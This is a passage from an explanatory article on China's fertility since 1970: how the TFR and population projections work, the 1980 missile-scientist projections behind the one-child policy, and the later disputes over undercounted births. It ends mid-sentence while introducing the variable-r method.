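# China's fertility after the one-child policy: what forecasters expected and what happened

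## How fertility is measured and how a population is projected

When China ended its one-child policy at the start of 2016, it was projected to have 14.33 million births in 2025 (Yi Fuxian, *Can China reverse its demographic decline?*, 2026). It recorded 7.92 million (Global Times, *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines*, 2026).

The one-child policy, in force nationally from 1980 to 2015, limited most urban couples to one child and, from the mid-1980s, let many rural couples have a second if the first was a girl. Fertility started falling before the policy and continued to fall after it. A Chinese woman would have about six children over her life at the birth rates of 1970, and about one at those of the mid-2020s. Throughout this period, Chinese officials, academics and the United Nations published expectations about how many children women would have and what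 the consequences would be. Comparing those expectations with what happened requires several measures that have similar names but change in different ways.

### Measures of fertility

The standard measure of fertility is the total fertility rate (TFR), the number of children a woman would have over her life if she experienced a given year's birth rates at every age. To calculate it, a statistician divides the births to women of each age by the number of women of that age and adds up the results. Suppose that in one year every 1,000 women aged 20 to 24 have 60 babies, and the figures for the next four five-year age bands are 110, 80, 40 and 10. The rates sum to 300 per 1,000, or 0.3 children per woman per year. A woman spends five years in each band, so the TFR is five times 0.3, or 1.5.

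The woman in the definition is imaginary, because she goes through all her childbearing ages in a single year. She is also assumed to survive those ages, as the methodology report for the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) defines the TFR for women "not subject to mortality". Because of these assumptions, the TFR does not depend on how many women there are. The crude birth rate, or births per 1,000 people of all ages, falls when a population grows older even if couples behave as before.

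Replacement fertility is the TFR at which each generation replaces itself, about 2.1. It is slightly above two because more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. For example, if 1,000 women have 2.1 children each, at the usual ratio of 105 boys to 100 girls, 1,024 of their 2,100 children are girls. If 98 percent of those girls live to childbearing age, 1,004 of them replace the original 1,000 women. Replacement fertility is higher where the ratio of boys to girls is higher. Yi gives a ratio of 119 to 100 among Chinese six-year-olds in 2010. With that ratio at birth and the same survival rate, replacement fertility would be about 2.23. With the usual ratio and the same survival rate, a TFR of 1.0 leaves 478 daughters to replace 1,000 mothers.

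Cohort fertility is the average number of children that women born in a given year have had by the end of their childbearing years. If 1,000 women born in 1970 had 1,600 children by the time they turned 50, their cohort fertility is 1.6. This figure is final, but for women born in 1995 it won't be known until about 2045. To estimate it sooner, demographers follow one group of women through the yearly birth rates, taking the rate at age 20 in one year, at 21 in the next, and so on. Gonnella, Kantorova and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Fertility Measures Derived from Wpp 2024*, do this with UN rates for women born between 1935 and 2055, so much or all of the figure for the younger women is projected.

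The TFR and cohort fertility differ when women change the age at which they have children. If every woman in a country has two children, but the average age at birth rises gradually by one year over a decade, those ten years contain only nine years' worth of births. The TFR drops from 2.0 to 1.8 while the average age is rising and returns to 2.0 when it stops, even though every woman still has two children. This is a tempo effect, a temporary rise or fall in the TFR caused by women having children earlier or later.

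The gap between yearly fertility rates and completed family size can be large. Myrskylä, Goldstein and Cheng, in *New cohort fertility forecasts for the developed world*, estimated completed family sizes for 37 developed countries and found them considerably higher than the low yearly rates of recent decades had suggested, which fits the view that women were mostly having children later. So a forecaster who sees a TFR of 1.5 cannot tell from that figure alone whether women are postponing births, in which case the rate should recover by itself, or having fewer children, in which case it will not.

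Tempo effects can also raise the TFR. *From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (Guo, Yi and Zhang, 2026), a review of Chinese population policy, attributes the rise in the TFR from 1.67 in 2011 to 1.80 in 2017 mainly to tempo, as older couples who had been waiting for permission to have a second child had one when the rules changed. After that, the backlog was gone. The rise was not purely a tempo effect, since some of those couples would never have had a second child under the old rule. But it was temporary either way, and a forecaster who assumed the TFR would stay at 1.80 would have been wrong.

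Population momentum is growth or decline that continues after fertility changes because of how many people are already in the childbearing ages or about to reach them. Consider a population of 700, made up of 100 old people, 200 parents and 400 children. If the children grow up and have just enough children to replace themselves, one generation later there are 200 old people, 400 parents and 400 children, for a total of 1,000. After another generation at replacement fertility, the total reaches 1,200 and stays there. If the population instead starts with 400 old people, 200 parents and 100 children, it shrinks from 700 to 400 and then to 300, even though fertility returns to replacement at once.

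China was in the first position in the 1980s and is in the second now. By Yi's figures, the number of women aged 20 to 34, who have 85 percent of the country's babies, will fall from 105 million in 2025 to 58 million by 2050. If birth rates stayed the same, births to this age group would fall by about 45 percent. The projection involves little guesswork, because women aged 20 to 34 in 2050 will have been born from 2016 to 2030, and most of those years have already passed.

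### A projection, step by step

The usual way to project a population is the cohort-component projection, which the UN Population Division has used for individual countries since 1963. It worked in five-year steps until its 2022 revision and has worked in single years since. The method rests on a piece of bookkeeping:

*population at the end of the year = population at the start + births − deaths + net migration*

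What makes it more than bookkeeping is that the demographer applies it to every age and each sex separately. One annual round, with invented numbers for a single age group, goes like this:

1. Take the population on 1 January by sex and single year of age. Say it includes 1,000,000 women aged 29.
2. Multiply each group by its survival ratio, the share of its members who live to the next age. At a ratio of 0.999, 999,000 of these women reach 30.
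3. Multiply the average number of women at each age during the year by the birth rate for that age. About a million women at 0.09 births each have 90,000 babies. Do the same for every childbearing age and add up the results.
4. Divide the babies into boys and girls, here about 46,000 and 44,000, and apply a survival ratio to them too. The survivors enter the population at age 0.
5. Add the people who moved in and subtract those who moved out, again by age and sex. A net inflow of 500 women makes the group 999,500.
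6. Start again with the new population, everyone now a year older.

The girls who enter at step 4 have no children in the calculation for close to twenty years. Over ten years, almost every future mother is therefore already alive and in the starting count, so a projection of births can be badly wrong only if that count of women or the assumed birth rates were wrong. Chinese demographers have long disputed their census counts. Over fifty years the errors compound, because if fewer girls are born than projected, there are also fewer mothers later.

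The UN report notes that the projection method is not complete on its own, because it requires assumptions about future fertility, mortality and migration. For the medium variant, the central path in its projections, the UN uses the average of several thousand simulated paths for fertility and mortality and the median path for migration. The high and low variants are cruder. They set the TFR half a child above or below the medium variant, with the difference phased in over the first ten years. Half a child is 10 percent of the TFR for a country at 5.0, but 50 percent for a country at 1.0. These two variants show how much the fertility assumption affects the projection, but they have no probabilities attached. The UN separately publishes prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the outcome 80 or 95 percent of the time.

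### How births can halve

Step 3 has a useful short form. If the number of women is about the same at each childbearing age, then

*births in a year ≈ TFR × average number of women at each childbearing age*

Births depend on both the number of women of childbearing age and the TFR, so when both fall, births fall by more than either does. In an invented example, 10 million women at each age and a TFR of 1.5 produce 15 million births a year. If the number of women at each age falls by a fifth, to 8 million, and the TFR falls by a third, to 1.0, births fall by 47 percent, to 8 million.

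The research firm Rhodium Group reports in *China's demographic future* that the number of Chinese women of childbearing age fell by 13 percent over the decade to 2025, to 213.7 million, while births more than halved. Rhodium attributes the difference to changed behaviour and preferences. These must explain most of it, but the comparison is rough because it counts a woman of 45 the same as one of 27. If the number of women in their late twenties fell faster than the total, some of the apparent change in behaviour is due to a change in age structure. The TFR largely avoids this problem because it is calculated from the birth rate at each age.

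### Projection, forecast and target

A projection calculates what follows from stated assumptions. For example, a projection of births in 2040 that assumes the TFR stays at 1.5 can be arithmetically correct even if the TFR changes. The UN publishes a scenario in which every country's fertility stays at its 2024 level for the rest of the century, and it would be unreasonable to count this as a failed forecast when fertility changes. It is fair to fault a projection for assumptions that turn out wrong only if the author presented them as likely.

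A forecast should be judged against the outcome because it is what its author expects to happen. When a government misses a target, the policy may have failed or the target may have been a bad idea, but the miss is not a forecasting error, because a target is what the government wants rather than what it expects.

The UN's medium variant is formally a projection, but in practice nearly everyone reads it as a forecast. It is the centre of a simulated range of outcomes, so that reading seems fair as long as the reader also looks at the range.

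China's figure of 1.8 children per woman is harder to classify because it was used as both an estimate and a target. Guo and colleagues recount that in 2000, experts working for the family planning commission, the government body that ran the birth limits, estimated that the TFR had been around 1.8 throughout the 1990s. In 2007 a government research group made the figure a target, writing that the rate "should be maintained at around 1.8 for the next 30 years". In the same report, the group warned that fertility had a strong potential to rebound, and used this forecast to argue for keeping the limits. A TFR near 1.0 in the 2020s counts heavily against the forecast, but it does not refute the target, which described what the group wanted to happen.

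### Policy dates and the TFR since 1970

The main changes of policy, most of them from the list that Guo and colleagues compiled, are these:

- **1971–1973:** The State Council, China's cabinet, calls for planned population growth in July 1971. The later, longer, fewer campaign formally follows in December 1973, demanding marriage in the mid-twenties, at least three years between births and no more than two children.
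- **September 1980:** The Communist Party's Central Committee publishes an open letter calling for one child per couple, the formal start of the one-child policy.
- **1984:** The central government lets some rural couples have a second child. Some provinces apply this to couples whose first child is a girl.
- **1991:** Birth control becomes a test of every local government's performance, and provinces deny promotion to officials who miss their targets.
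- **2002:** The Population and Family Planning Law puts the limits into statute.
- **November 2013:** The selective two-child policy allows a second child where one partner is an only child.
- **October 2015:** The leadership announces the universal two-child policy, which takes effect in January 2016.
- **2021:** The three-child policy raises the limit again and ends the fines for extra births.
- **July 2025:** The government introduces a subsidy of 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, and makes the last year of public preschool free from the autumn.

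The table below combines several sources because no single one covers the TFR equally well for the whole period. The first two values come from the World Bank's annual series, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes in FRED as *Fertility Rate, Total for China*. The last comes from Caixin Global's *China's population decline accelerates as births hit modern era low in 2025* (2026). The rest come from Guo and colleagues, who draw on Chinese surveys, the 2020 census and the UN series.

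| Year | TFR | Source | Where estimates differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 6.1 | FRED | Some series are a few tenths lower |
| 1974 | 4.2 | FRED | |
| 1978 | under 3 | Guo and colleagues | |
| 1991 | 1.65 | Guo and colleagues, from an official survey | Most scholars then thought it far too low |
| 1992 | 1.52 | Guo and colleagues, from the same survey | As for 1991 |
| Late 1990s | 1.8 or under 1.5 | Guo and colleagues, who report both | The higher value is the official one, the lower that of the demographer Guo Zhigang |
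| 2011 | 1.67 | Guo and colleagues | |
| 2017 | 1.80 | Guo and colleagues | Another series has about 1.7 |
| 2020 | 1.3 | Guo and colleagues, from the statistics bureau | |
| 2023 | 1.0 | Guo and colleagues | |
| 2025 | 0.96 | Caixin Global | Another estimate is 0.93 |

The direction of the trend is certain, but small differences between rows are unreliable. The drop of half a child between 2017 and 2020, for instance, partly reflects a switch between sources. A new census can also change the TFR of twenty years earlier. To estimate past fertility, the UN Population Division runs its projection method from one census to the next, compares the result with the second census count, and adjusts births, deaths and migration until the two agree. The 2024 revision is still the UN's latest, and Our World in Data, a website that republishes the series, expects its next update in July 2027. Until then,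 the UN's estimates stop at 2023, and its figures for 2024 and 2025 are projections.

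## The projections behind the one-child policy, 1970 to 1980

### The fall in fertility before the policy

About two-thirds of the fall in China's total fertility rate since 1970 had happened by 1978, two years before the one-child policy began. Gu and Cai (2011), in an expert paper for the United Nations, put the rate at 5.81 children per woman in 1970 and 2.72 in 1978. Annual births fell from more than 27 million to about 17 million over the same period, according to Guo and colleagues.

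The fall in fertility coincided with the "later, longer, fewer" campaign. Provinces and cities set up Family Planning Leading Groups to enforce it, and the state placed birth planning workers in villages and urban workplaces. The campaign was officially voluntary. In *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, Goodkind (2017) notes that experts disagree about how voluntary it was in practice, and he sides with those who stress coercion. Economists estimate that the campaign accounted for between about 30 percent and about half of the fall.

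Two of the campaign's three demands, later marriage and longer gaps between births, delayed births, so part of the fall in the TFR was a tempo effect from postponed births and would eventually reverse. In 1979 nobody could tell how large that part was, which gave officials good reason to doubt that a TFR of 2.7 would last.

Officials set targets for a different measure, the rate of natural increase, which is births minus deaths per 1,000 people. In February 1978 Premier Hua Guofeng set the goal of bringing it below 10 within three years. The Christian Science Monitor's *China*, a report of February 1980, still put it at 12. Liang Zhongtang's essay *「一胎化」政策形成的時代背景* (2009) describes how Hua's goal turned into a one-child rule. Liang, a demographer, proposed a two-child alternative at the time, so he has a stake in the story. By his account, a State Council group under Vice-Premier Chen Muhua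 met in June 1978 to work out how to reach the goal. By October the Central Committee had endorsed the group's formula that one child was best and two the maximum. A national meeting in January 1979 called for economic penalties on couples who had a second child, and that December Chen told officials that the part of the formula allowing two children had been dropped.

### Missile scientists at Chengdu

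China's demographers were in a weak position to question such a rule. In 1957 the economist Ma Yinchu, president of Peking University, published an argument for birth control. Mao opposed it, and Ma lost his post in 1960. The demographer Liu Zheng told The Christian Science Monitor that population theory then became a "forbidden zone".

Weapons scientists had more protection. Military officials sent Song Jian, a missile expert trained in Moscow, to a launch site in the Gobi Desert for part of the Cultural Revolution to keep him out of the turmoil, according to a 2024 news report on the Chinese-language website Wenxuecity. He also had the backing of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser, according to the UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010).

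Song found his method in Europe. In 1975 he met the mathematician Geert Jan Olsder at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, and they met again at a conference in Finland in 1978. Olsder recalls telling him how mathematicians, prompted by warnings that the world's resources were limited, had applied their models to birth rates. Song's colleague Li Guangyuan gave Liang a slightly different account. He said the hosts of a European trip in 1978 gave Song a pile of papers on population forecasting, and Song passed them on to Li when he got home. Li got data from the statistics bureau and the Ministry of Public Security and started running projections on a computer.

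In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy*, Greenhalgh (2003) traces the policy's core ideas to Western science. American commentators had usually blamed the policy on a repressive communist regime. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she argues that Song Jian "boldly and arbitrarily" modified the work of the Club of Rome, the group that commissioned *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

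Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system, such as a rocket, towards a desired state by adjusting an input. In a population, the state is the number of people at each age and the input is the TFR. The yearly calculation is much the same as in a cohort-component projection, but a demographer has to predict the TFR, because couples decide how many children to have. A control engineer treats it as a setting and works out what value would bring the population to the size that planners want. The Chinese systems engineer Wang Huanchen openly called population control a typical problem for his field in *系统工程和人口控制*, an article on systems engineering and population control.

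When Li asked to attend the first national symposium on population theory, in Beijing in November 1978, Liu Zheng let him listen but would not make him a delegate or give him the papers. Liang, who attended the second symposium, in Chengdu in December 1979, remembers Li winning over the audience there. Li told the delegates that once he had entered the data, his computer could print a hundred-year projection in under an hour. The deputy head of the State Council's family planning group, who was on the platform, listened with evident pleasure. Researchers from Xi'an Jiaotong University had been doing similar work but made much less of an impression. Liang attributes this to their less lively speaker and to the political advantages of the missile ministry, where Song and Li worked.

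### The scenarios

Song and Li projected six scenarios, each with its own assumption about fertility. Beijing newspapers announced the results on 14 February 1980, and The Christian Science Monitor passed on four of the scenarios from the *Guangming Daily*, a national newspaper for intellectuals:

| Assumed TFR | Population in 2000 | Peak | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, the level of 1975 | 1.414 billion | None by 2080 | 2.923 billion in 2050, 4.26 billion in 2080 |
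| 2.0 | – | 1.539 billion in 2052 | Slow decline after the peak |
| 1.5 | 1.125 billion | 1.172 billion in 2027 | – |
| 1.0, reached by 1985 | – | 1.054 billion in 2004 | 960 million in 2028, 613 million in 2060, 370 million in 2080 |

Later writers quote the first scenario for different years. Goodkind cites a population of more than 3 billion by 2050, and Wenxuecity cites 4.26 billion by 2080. Both figures come from the same projection, though Goodkind rounds up slightly. The 1980 figure for 2050 is 2.923 billion, and at the projection's rate of growth the population would pass 3 billion about two years later.

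### How three children each become four billion people

Four billion Chinese sounds absurd, but the arithmetic is sound. A rough version takes four steps:

1. Three children per woman means 1.46 daughters, at the usual ratio of 105 boys to 100 girls. If 96 percent of the daughters live to have children of their own, 1.40 of them replace each mother. Each generation is therefore 40 percent larger than the one before.
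2. If women are 27 on average when they give birth, a century holds about 3.7 generations.
3. Growth of 40 percent, compounded 3.7 times, multiplies a population by about 3.5. China had about 960 million people at the end of the 1970s, so this gives 3.3 billion.
4. Most of the remaining 900 million or so comes from population momentum, since China had many children and young adults and few old people.

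The published figures show momentum. With the TFR fixed at 3, projected population growth slows from about 1.8 percent a year up to 2000 to 1.5 percent over the next half-century and 1.3 percent after 2050. By then the age structure has nearly settled, and the population grows by 40 percent every 27 years, which matches the first step.

Because growth compounds, small changes in the assumed TFR greatly change the projected population. A constant TFR of 2.72, the 1978 level, instead of 3 lowers the projection for 2080 by about a billion people.

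### A conditional projection read as a forecast

The first scenario was a correct calculation of how many people China would have if its women had three children each for a century, but a poor forecast of what would happen without a one-child policy. The TFR had fallen below 3 before Li spoke at Chengdu, and it was still falling. Ma Yingtong, a demographer who later advised the family planning commission, puts it at 2.28 in 1980, close to replacement. For the population to reach four billion, Chinese women would have had to return to the birth rates of 1975 and keep them for almost four generations, however rich, urban or educated the country became.

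Retellings of the projection left out its condition. According to Wenxuecity, scientists told China's leaders that the country would have more than 4 billion people in a hundred years unless it started limiting births. But China had been limiting births since the early 1970s. The realistic alternative to a one-child rule was to continue the "later, longer, fewer" policy, under which the total fertility rate had more than halved.

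The projection of 4.26 billion people alarmed readers, but the lowest one did not. It showed that with a TFR of 1.0, the population would fall by more than 60 percent in a century, to 370 million. This projection deserved to be taken at least as seriously, since officials were trying to bring fertility down to that level. They treated it as a solution, and nobody seems to have asked how a government would raise the TFR again.

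Extrapolating the recent fall in the birth rate also produced a wrong forecast. The summary of *The Economic Development of China*, published in Scientific American in September 1980, raised the prospect of a stable population by 2000 because the birth rate was declining. The population kept growing for two decades after 2000. The forecast may have underestimated population momentum, which Song and Li had calculated correctly.

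### The case for alarm

Officials had a better argument than the hundred-year projection. Women born in the 1950s were having most of the babies in the late 1970s, and the larger group born in the 1960s would take over from them during the 1980s. China had 19 to 23 million births a year between 1950 and 1957, but mostly more than 25 million a year from 1962 to 1970, with nearly 30 million in 1963. A larger share of the later group also survived, because deaths before the age of five fell from 206 per 1,000 births in 1950 to 111 in 1970.

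If the number of women at each childbearing age rises by a quarter, a cautious estimate of the difference between the two groups, the TFR has to fall by a fifth, from 2.72 to about 2.2, to keep births level. If the tempo effect of the 1970s wore off at the same time, births would rise even if no couple wanted a larger family than before.

Guo and colleagues treat this wave as the main reason for the abrupt tightening between 1978 and 1980. The forecast was well founded, because the future mothers were already alive, and it came true. Annual births passed 22 million in the second half of the 1980s, even with the one-child policy in force. But because the wave would pass in about a generation, it was a good reason to spread births out over more years and a much weaker reason to hold nearly every couple to one child.

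### Did the projections cause the policy?

Greenhalgh argues in *Missile Science, Population Science* that Song persuaded China's leaders that his solution was "the only way out". Guo and colleagues largely follow her, writing that the computer models overwhelmed the social scientists' more cautious arguments at Chengdu and alarmed the central leadership.

Liang thinks the dates rule this out. Officials had been promoting one child per couple since 1978, and in January 1979, almost a year before Chengdu, they had called for penalties on second births. He also points to letters that Qian Xuesen and the economist Xu Dixin wrote to Chen Muhua in February 1980, and to her reply at the end of that month. He concludes from these that she had not known of Song's work until then. He attributes the rule to Chen Muhua, perhaps under the influence of Chen Yun, the party's senior economic planner, and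 thinks Song's group at most publicized a decision that others had made.

Liang's dates are hard to reconcile with Greenhalgh's account of where the rule came from, but they are less damaging to a more modest version of her argument. In early 1980 the leadership had still not publicly committed itself to a nationwide one-child limit, and demographers were still proposing alternatives. Computer projections backed by the prestige of the missile programme could well have helped to exclude those alternatives. Olsder guesses that China would have adopted some kind of population policy even if he and Song had never met, but perhaps later.

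### The 1.2 billion target and the two-child alternative

Liang lists three government targets as the official reasons for the one-child rule: natural increase below 10 per 1,000 by 1980, zero growth by 2000, and, from February 1980, a population held to about 1.2 billion at the end of the century. Chen Muhua said on 2 February that this last target could be met only if 95 percent of urban couples and 90 percent of rural couples had a single child. Hua Guofeng repeated the 1.2 billion figure to the National People's Congress on 7 September.

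The published scenarios contradict Chen. With a TFR of 1.5, China would have had 1.125 billion people in 2000, 75 million below the ceiling. Linear interpolation between the scenarios for TFRs of 1.5 and 3.0 gives about 1.22 billion for a TFR of 2.0, just above the ceiling. Liang makes the same point using the 1982 census, from which many people, including Song, calculated that a strict one-child rule would give a population of only 1.06 billion in 2000. Liang concludes that a ceiling of 1.2 billion left room for every rural couple to have two children.

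Zero growth by 2000 was a far more demanding target. Liu Zheng told The Christian Science Monitor that China could not reach it unless couples had no more than one child each by 1985, and the scenarios support his claim. At a TFR of 1.0, the population peaks in 2004, and at 1.5, it grows until 2027. China's leaders used both targets to justify the one-child rule, but whether the rule was needed depended on which target they cared about.

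In 1979 Liang proposed a limit of two children, with late marriage and wide spacing between births. Goodkind describes the proposal as essentially a return to the "later, longer, fewer" policy. In 1985 John Bongaarts and Susan Greenhalgh tested it against the official target and showed that it could keep China's population under 1.2 billion in 2000.

The delay makes this possible through another tempo effect. If women's average age at childbirth rises by two years over the two decades to 2000, only eighteen years' worth of births occur in those twenty years. At around 20 million births a year, that is 40 million fewer people, which lowers the rough figure from 1.22 billion to 1.18 billion. Later births also lengthen the generations, so growth stays slower for as long as women keep having children at the later ages.

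The test showed that a two-child rule could have met the target if couples had obeyed it. Couples did not fully obey the one-child rule. Liang estimated that full compliance with the limits would have produced a population of at most 1.1 billion in 2000, but that year's census counted 1.24 billion people and the government announced 1.26 billion. A two-child plan with as many extra births would also have missed the target. But couples might have followed a two-child rule more willingly, and the government would have had less reason to use force.

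### Ageing and the Open Letter

The Christian Science Monitor reported that, according to official experts, China would not have to worry about an ageing population for several decades, even with one child per couple. People aged 65 or over made up 4.8 percent of the population in 1978, and the experts expected the share to reach only 8.9 percent by 2000. In the United States and in East and West Germany, it had already passed 10 percent by 1975.

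This forecast was fairly safe because everyone who would be 65 or older in 2000 was already at least 45 in 1980. A birth policy could change only the number of younger people. But a forecast that stopped in 2000 left out most of the policy's effect on population aging, since a couple who were 25 when they had their only child in 1980 would not turn 65 until 2020.

The Central Committee published its Open Letter to members of the Party and the Communist Youth League on 25 September 1980. The letter was a petition asking members to limit their families voluntarily, but Gu and Cai note that the limit soon became compulsory for most citizens. The Committee presented the limit as temporary, writing that the especially tense problem of population growth could ease in 30 years and that China could then adopt a different population policy.

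The Committee's 30-year period fits the argument for alarm much better than it fits the hundred-year curve. The Committee was about right that the large cohorts would have had nearly all their children by 2010, since a woman born in 1970, at the end of the baby boom, turned 40 that year. But the TFR fell below replacement in the early 1990s, long before the 30 years were up, and the government did not let all couples have a second child until 2016.

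## Fertility below replacement and the dispute over the count, 1981 to 2013

### The birth peak of the 1980s

The one-child policy did little to lower fertility in its first decade. The TFR was 2.72 in 1978 and around 2.5 for most of the 1980s, according to Gu and Cai. One reason was a new marriage law that let women marry at 20 instead of waiting until 23, as the "later, longer, fewer" campaign had required. Women aged 20 to 22 could now marry at the same time as those who had waited, so for a few years both groups were starting families at once.

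*China's fertility change* (Yang, Jiang and Sánchez-Barricarte, 2022) cites an estimate that postponement had lowered the TFR by 0.2 to 0.4 in the 1970s. Officials in 1979 were therefore right to expect part of the fall to reverse, but that part was small compared with the total fall of three children per woman.

The policy also caused bitter conflict in the countryside, where families wanted sons and needed labour. The central government responded in 1984 with Document No. 7, which let some rural couples apply for a second child but banned all other unplanned births, an approach known as "opening a small loophole, closing the big one". Provinces decided which couples qualified. Some allowed rural couples a second child if their first was a girl, and others exempted couples in which both partners were only children.

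The first of these exceptions became known, accurately, as the 1.5-child rule. About 49 percent of first children are girls, so couples would average 1.49 children if all of them had one child and those with a daughter had a second. In *论二孩晚育政策软着陆的必要性与可行性* (2005), a case for moving gradually to two children, the demographer Zeng Yi reports that 52.9 percent of the population lived under this rule.

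Demographers summarize the local rules as policy fertility, the average number of children couples would have if each had exactly as many as the rules allowed. *Child Underreporting, Fertility, and Sex Ratio Imbalance in China* (Goodkind 2011) gives 1.64 for about 1989 and 1.47 for 2000. The total fertility rate in 1989 was 2.24, so women were having, on average, roughly 0.6 more children than the rules allowed.

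The wave of births that officials had feared in 1979 lasted from 1985 to 1991 and peaked at about 25 million in 1987. Guo and colleagues attribute it partly to the 1984 relaxation, but the baby boomers of the 1960s reaching childbearing age must have mattered more, because the TFR was no higher than in 1978. The relaxation at most kept the TFR from falling.

### The 1991 decree and the hidden children

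The 1990 census showed that fertility was still above replacement, and the leadership blamed lax enforcement. A central decree of 1991 made local officials personally responsible for births outside the quota. Provinces then introduced a "one-vote veto", which denied promotion to any official who missed the birth target, whatever else he had achieved. Fines for parents roughly doubled, to two or three times annual wages. Economists cited by Guo and colleagues estimate that the veto accounts for close to half of the fall in fertility during the 1990s.

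Fertility seemed to fall suddenly. In 1992 the family planning commission surveyed about 380,000 people and got a TFR of 2.04 for 1990, 1.65 for 1991 and 1.52 for 1992. Hardly anyone believed these figures. Until then only developed countries had gone below replacement, and China was still largely a farming country. A decade of the one-child policy had barely moved the TFR, so a drop of almost a fifth in one year looked like an error. The government had also just given every local official a reason to hide births.

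The commission checked two provinces and found that 37.3 percent of newborns were missing from the records, which seemed to confirm the suspicion. But the two provinces can hardly have been typical, because the same omission rate nationwide would have meant a TFR of 2.4 in 1992, higher than before the crackdown.

Researchers had the same argument twice more, as Zhang and Zhao recount in *Reexamining China's fertility puzzle* (2006). A large sample survey in 1995 gave a TFR of 1.46, which researchers raised to between 1.69 and 1.87. They hoped the 2000 census would settle the matter, but it gave 1.22, and their corrected figures for the end of the century ranged from 1.58 to more than 1.8.

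Families did hide children. Before the 1990 census, the government promised not to punish parents who revealed a child born outside the quota, but some localities punished them anyway. Parents therefore had little reason to trust the same promise in 2000. Local officials also reported the birth figures by which their superiors judged them. They could enforce the quota, which was hard and made people hate them, or they could leave births out of their reports.

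Daughters were the most likely to be missing from the records. Goodkind follows the children born in 1993 through later counts. There were 119.7 boys for every 100 girls at age two, 114.1 at seven and 112.7 at twelve. Too few boys die between two and twelve to explain the drop, so girls whom parents had hidden as toddlers must have been counted later.

Most of the fall in the early 1990s was real, though. Later estimates put the TFR for 1992 well below replacement. Surveys that asked women about their past births give 1.57 or 1.59, estimates from the 2000 census are 1.67 or 1.68, and a series that Goodkind built to allow for hidden children has 1.82.

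### The forecasts of 2000 to 2007

The government published a new population forecast before it had the results of the 2000 census. *China's Population and Development in the 21st Century*, a white paper issued by the PRC State Council Information Office in December 2000, lists three population figures under the heading of targets. The first two are targets to keep the population within 1.33 billion by 2005 and 1.4 billion by 2010. The third, a peak of 1.6 billion by mid-century followed by a slow decline, is a forecast, since a government trying to limit births would not have wanted 1.6 billion people.

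China met both targets easily, with 1.31 billion people in 2005 and 1.34 billion in 2010. The white paper capped natural increase at 9 per 1,000 a year up to 2005 but put the 1999 rate at 8.77, so officials could meet the target without any further fall in the birth rate.

The white paper forecast that the population would grow by more than 10 million a year for the next decade or so and peak at 1.6 billion at mid-century. Instead, the population grew by about 7.5 million a year over that decade and peaked at 1.41 billion in 2021, almost 200 million below the forecast and about three decades early. The white paper gives no TFR for its projection, but a peak of 1.6 billion suggests fertility close to replacement, because Song and Li's 1980 scenario with a TFR of 2.0 peaked at 1.54 billion in 2052. Yet the same white paper reports that the TFR had already dropped below replacement.

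Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, forecast more accurately once they had the census. They expected the population to peak at around 1.45 billion between 2025 and 2030, according to *China's population not to top 1.6 billion, report* (People's Daily, 2005). That was only about 40 million people too high and less than a decade too late.

The national population strategy report, which more than 300 scholars spent two years preparing, returned to a higher population forecast. China Daily's *China's population will peak at 1.5 billion in the mid-2030s, experts predict* (2006) gave its findings in the headline. The report assumed that the TFR would stay at about 1.8, the report's own target. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the commission dated the peak to 2033 when it issued the report in January 2007. A news story quoted in Bayesian Heresy's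 *Too Efficient Family Planning?* (2007) gives the intermediate figures.

| Population in billions | 2005 | 2010 | 2020 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, 2000 | Within 1.33 (target) | Within 1.40 (target) | – | 1.60 around 2050 |
| Academy of Social Sciences, 2005 | – | – | – | 1.45 in 2025–2030 |
| Strategy report, 2007 | – | 1.36 | 1.45 | 1.50 in 2033 |
| Outcome | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.41 | 1.41 in 2021 |

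The strategy report's population forecast for 2010, published three years earlier, was about 20 million too high. Deaths change little from year to year, so most of the error must have come from overestimating births.

Its target of 1.8 children per woman was also higher than the birth limits allowed. If every couple had obeyed the rules in force in 2000, women would have had 1.47 children on average. Yet the report recommended keeping the rules, so China could reach the target only if couples broke them and had one extra birth for every three women.

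### How analysts corrected the count

Almost everyone agreed that the 2000 census's total fertility rate (TFR) of 1.22 was too low, but they disagreed about how many children to add. The long census questionnaire gave a birth rate of 10.0 per 1,000 people and the short one 11.4. A few months after releasing the results, the National Bureau of Statistics published a rate of 14.0, which implies a TFR of about 1.7. The family planning commission put the TFR at 1.8, and neither body explained how it reached its figure.

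Outside analysts looked for evidence that did not depend on parents admitting to a recent birth. The simplest method, which demographers call reverse survival, estimates past births from a later count of children. If a census finds 15 million ten-year-olds, and 97 percent of babies live to that age, then there were about 15.5 million births ten years earlier, whatever parents said at the time. Demographers then divide the births among mothers of different ages and calculate the TFR as usual. The estimate is too low if parents are still hiding ten-year-olds, and too high if enumerators count young migrants twice.

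Goodkind projected forwards from the 1990 census, adding births year by year at an assumed TFR, and compared the number of children expected in 2000 with the number in that year's census. He estimated that the 2000 census had missed 26 percent of children under five if the statistics bureau's adjusted fertility was right, and 17 percent if the lower rates that provinces reported were right. A mixture of sources, with a TFR falling from 2.19 in 1990 to 1.54 in 2000, gave 19 percent.

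This test is circular on its own, because the share of missing children depends on the fertility Goodkind assumed. He therefore checked it against a 2005 sample survey, when the same children were five years older and their parents had less reason to hide them. The survey implied about the same shortfall as the mixed series. He concluded that the 2000 census had missed a share of small children more than twice as large as the 1990 census had, and that the statistics bureau had been adding too many births since 1996.

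School enrolment data provided a check from outside the birth control system, since children need to register to attend school. Estimates based on these data tend to be higher than the others. The demographers Zhai Zhenwu and Chen Wei used them in 2005, and Goodkind considers them useful because the Ministry of Education had no birth quotas to meet. But Gu and Cai point out that economic incentives and migration inflated enrolment, and that changes to the school system made some year groups look larger than they were. They treat the enrolment estimates as an upper limit.

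Retherford, Choe and colleagues (2005), in *How Far Has Fertility in China Really Declined?*, used the own-children method, which matches the children in each household to their likely mothers and calculates each mother's age at the birth. They estimated that the TFR in 2000 was between 1.5 and 1.6. The method does not depend on mothers reporting births in the past year, but it misses children whose families left them off the form.

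A more ingenious solution appears in Cai's *An assessment of China's fertility level using the variable-r method* (2008). The method rests on an identity that holds for any population without migration:

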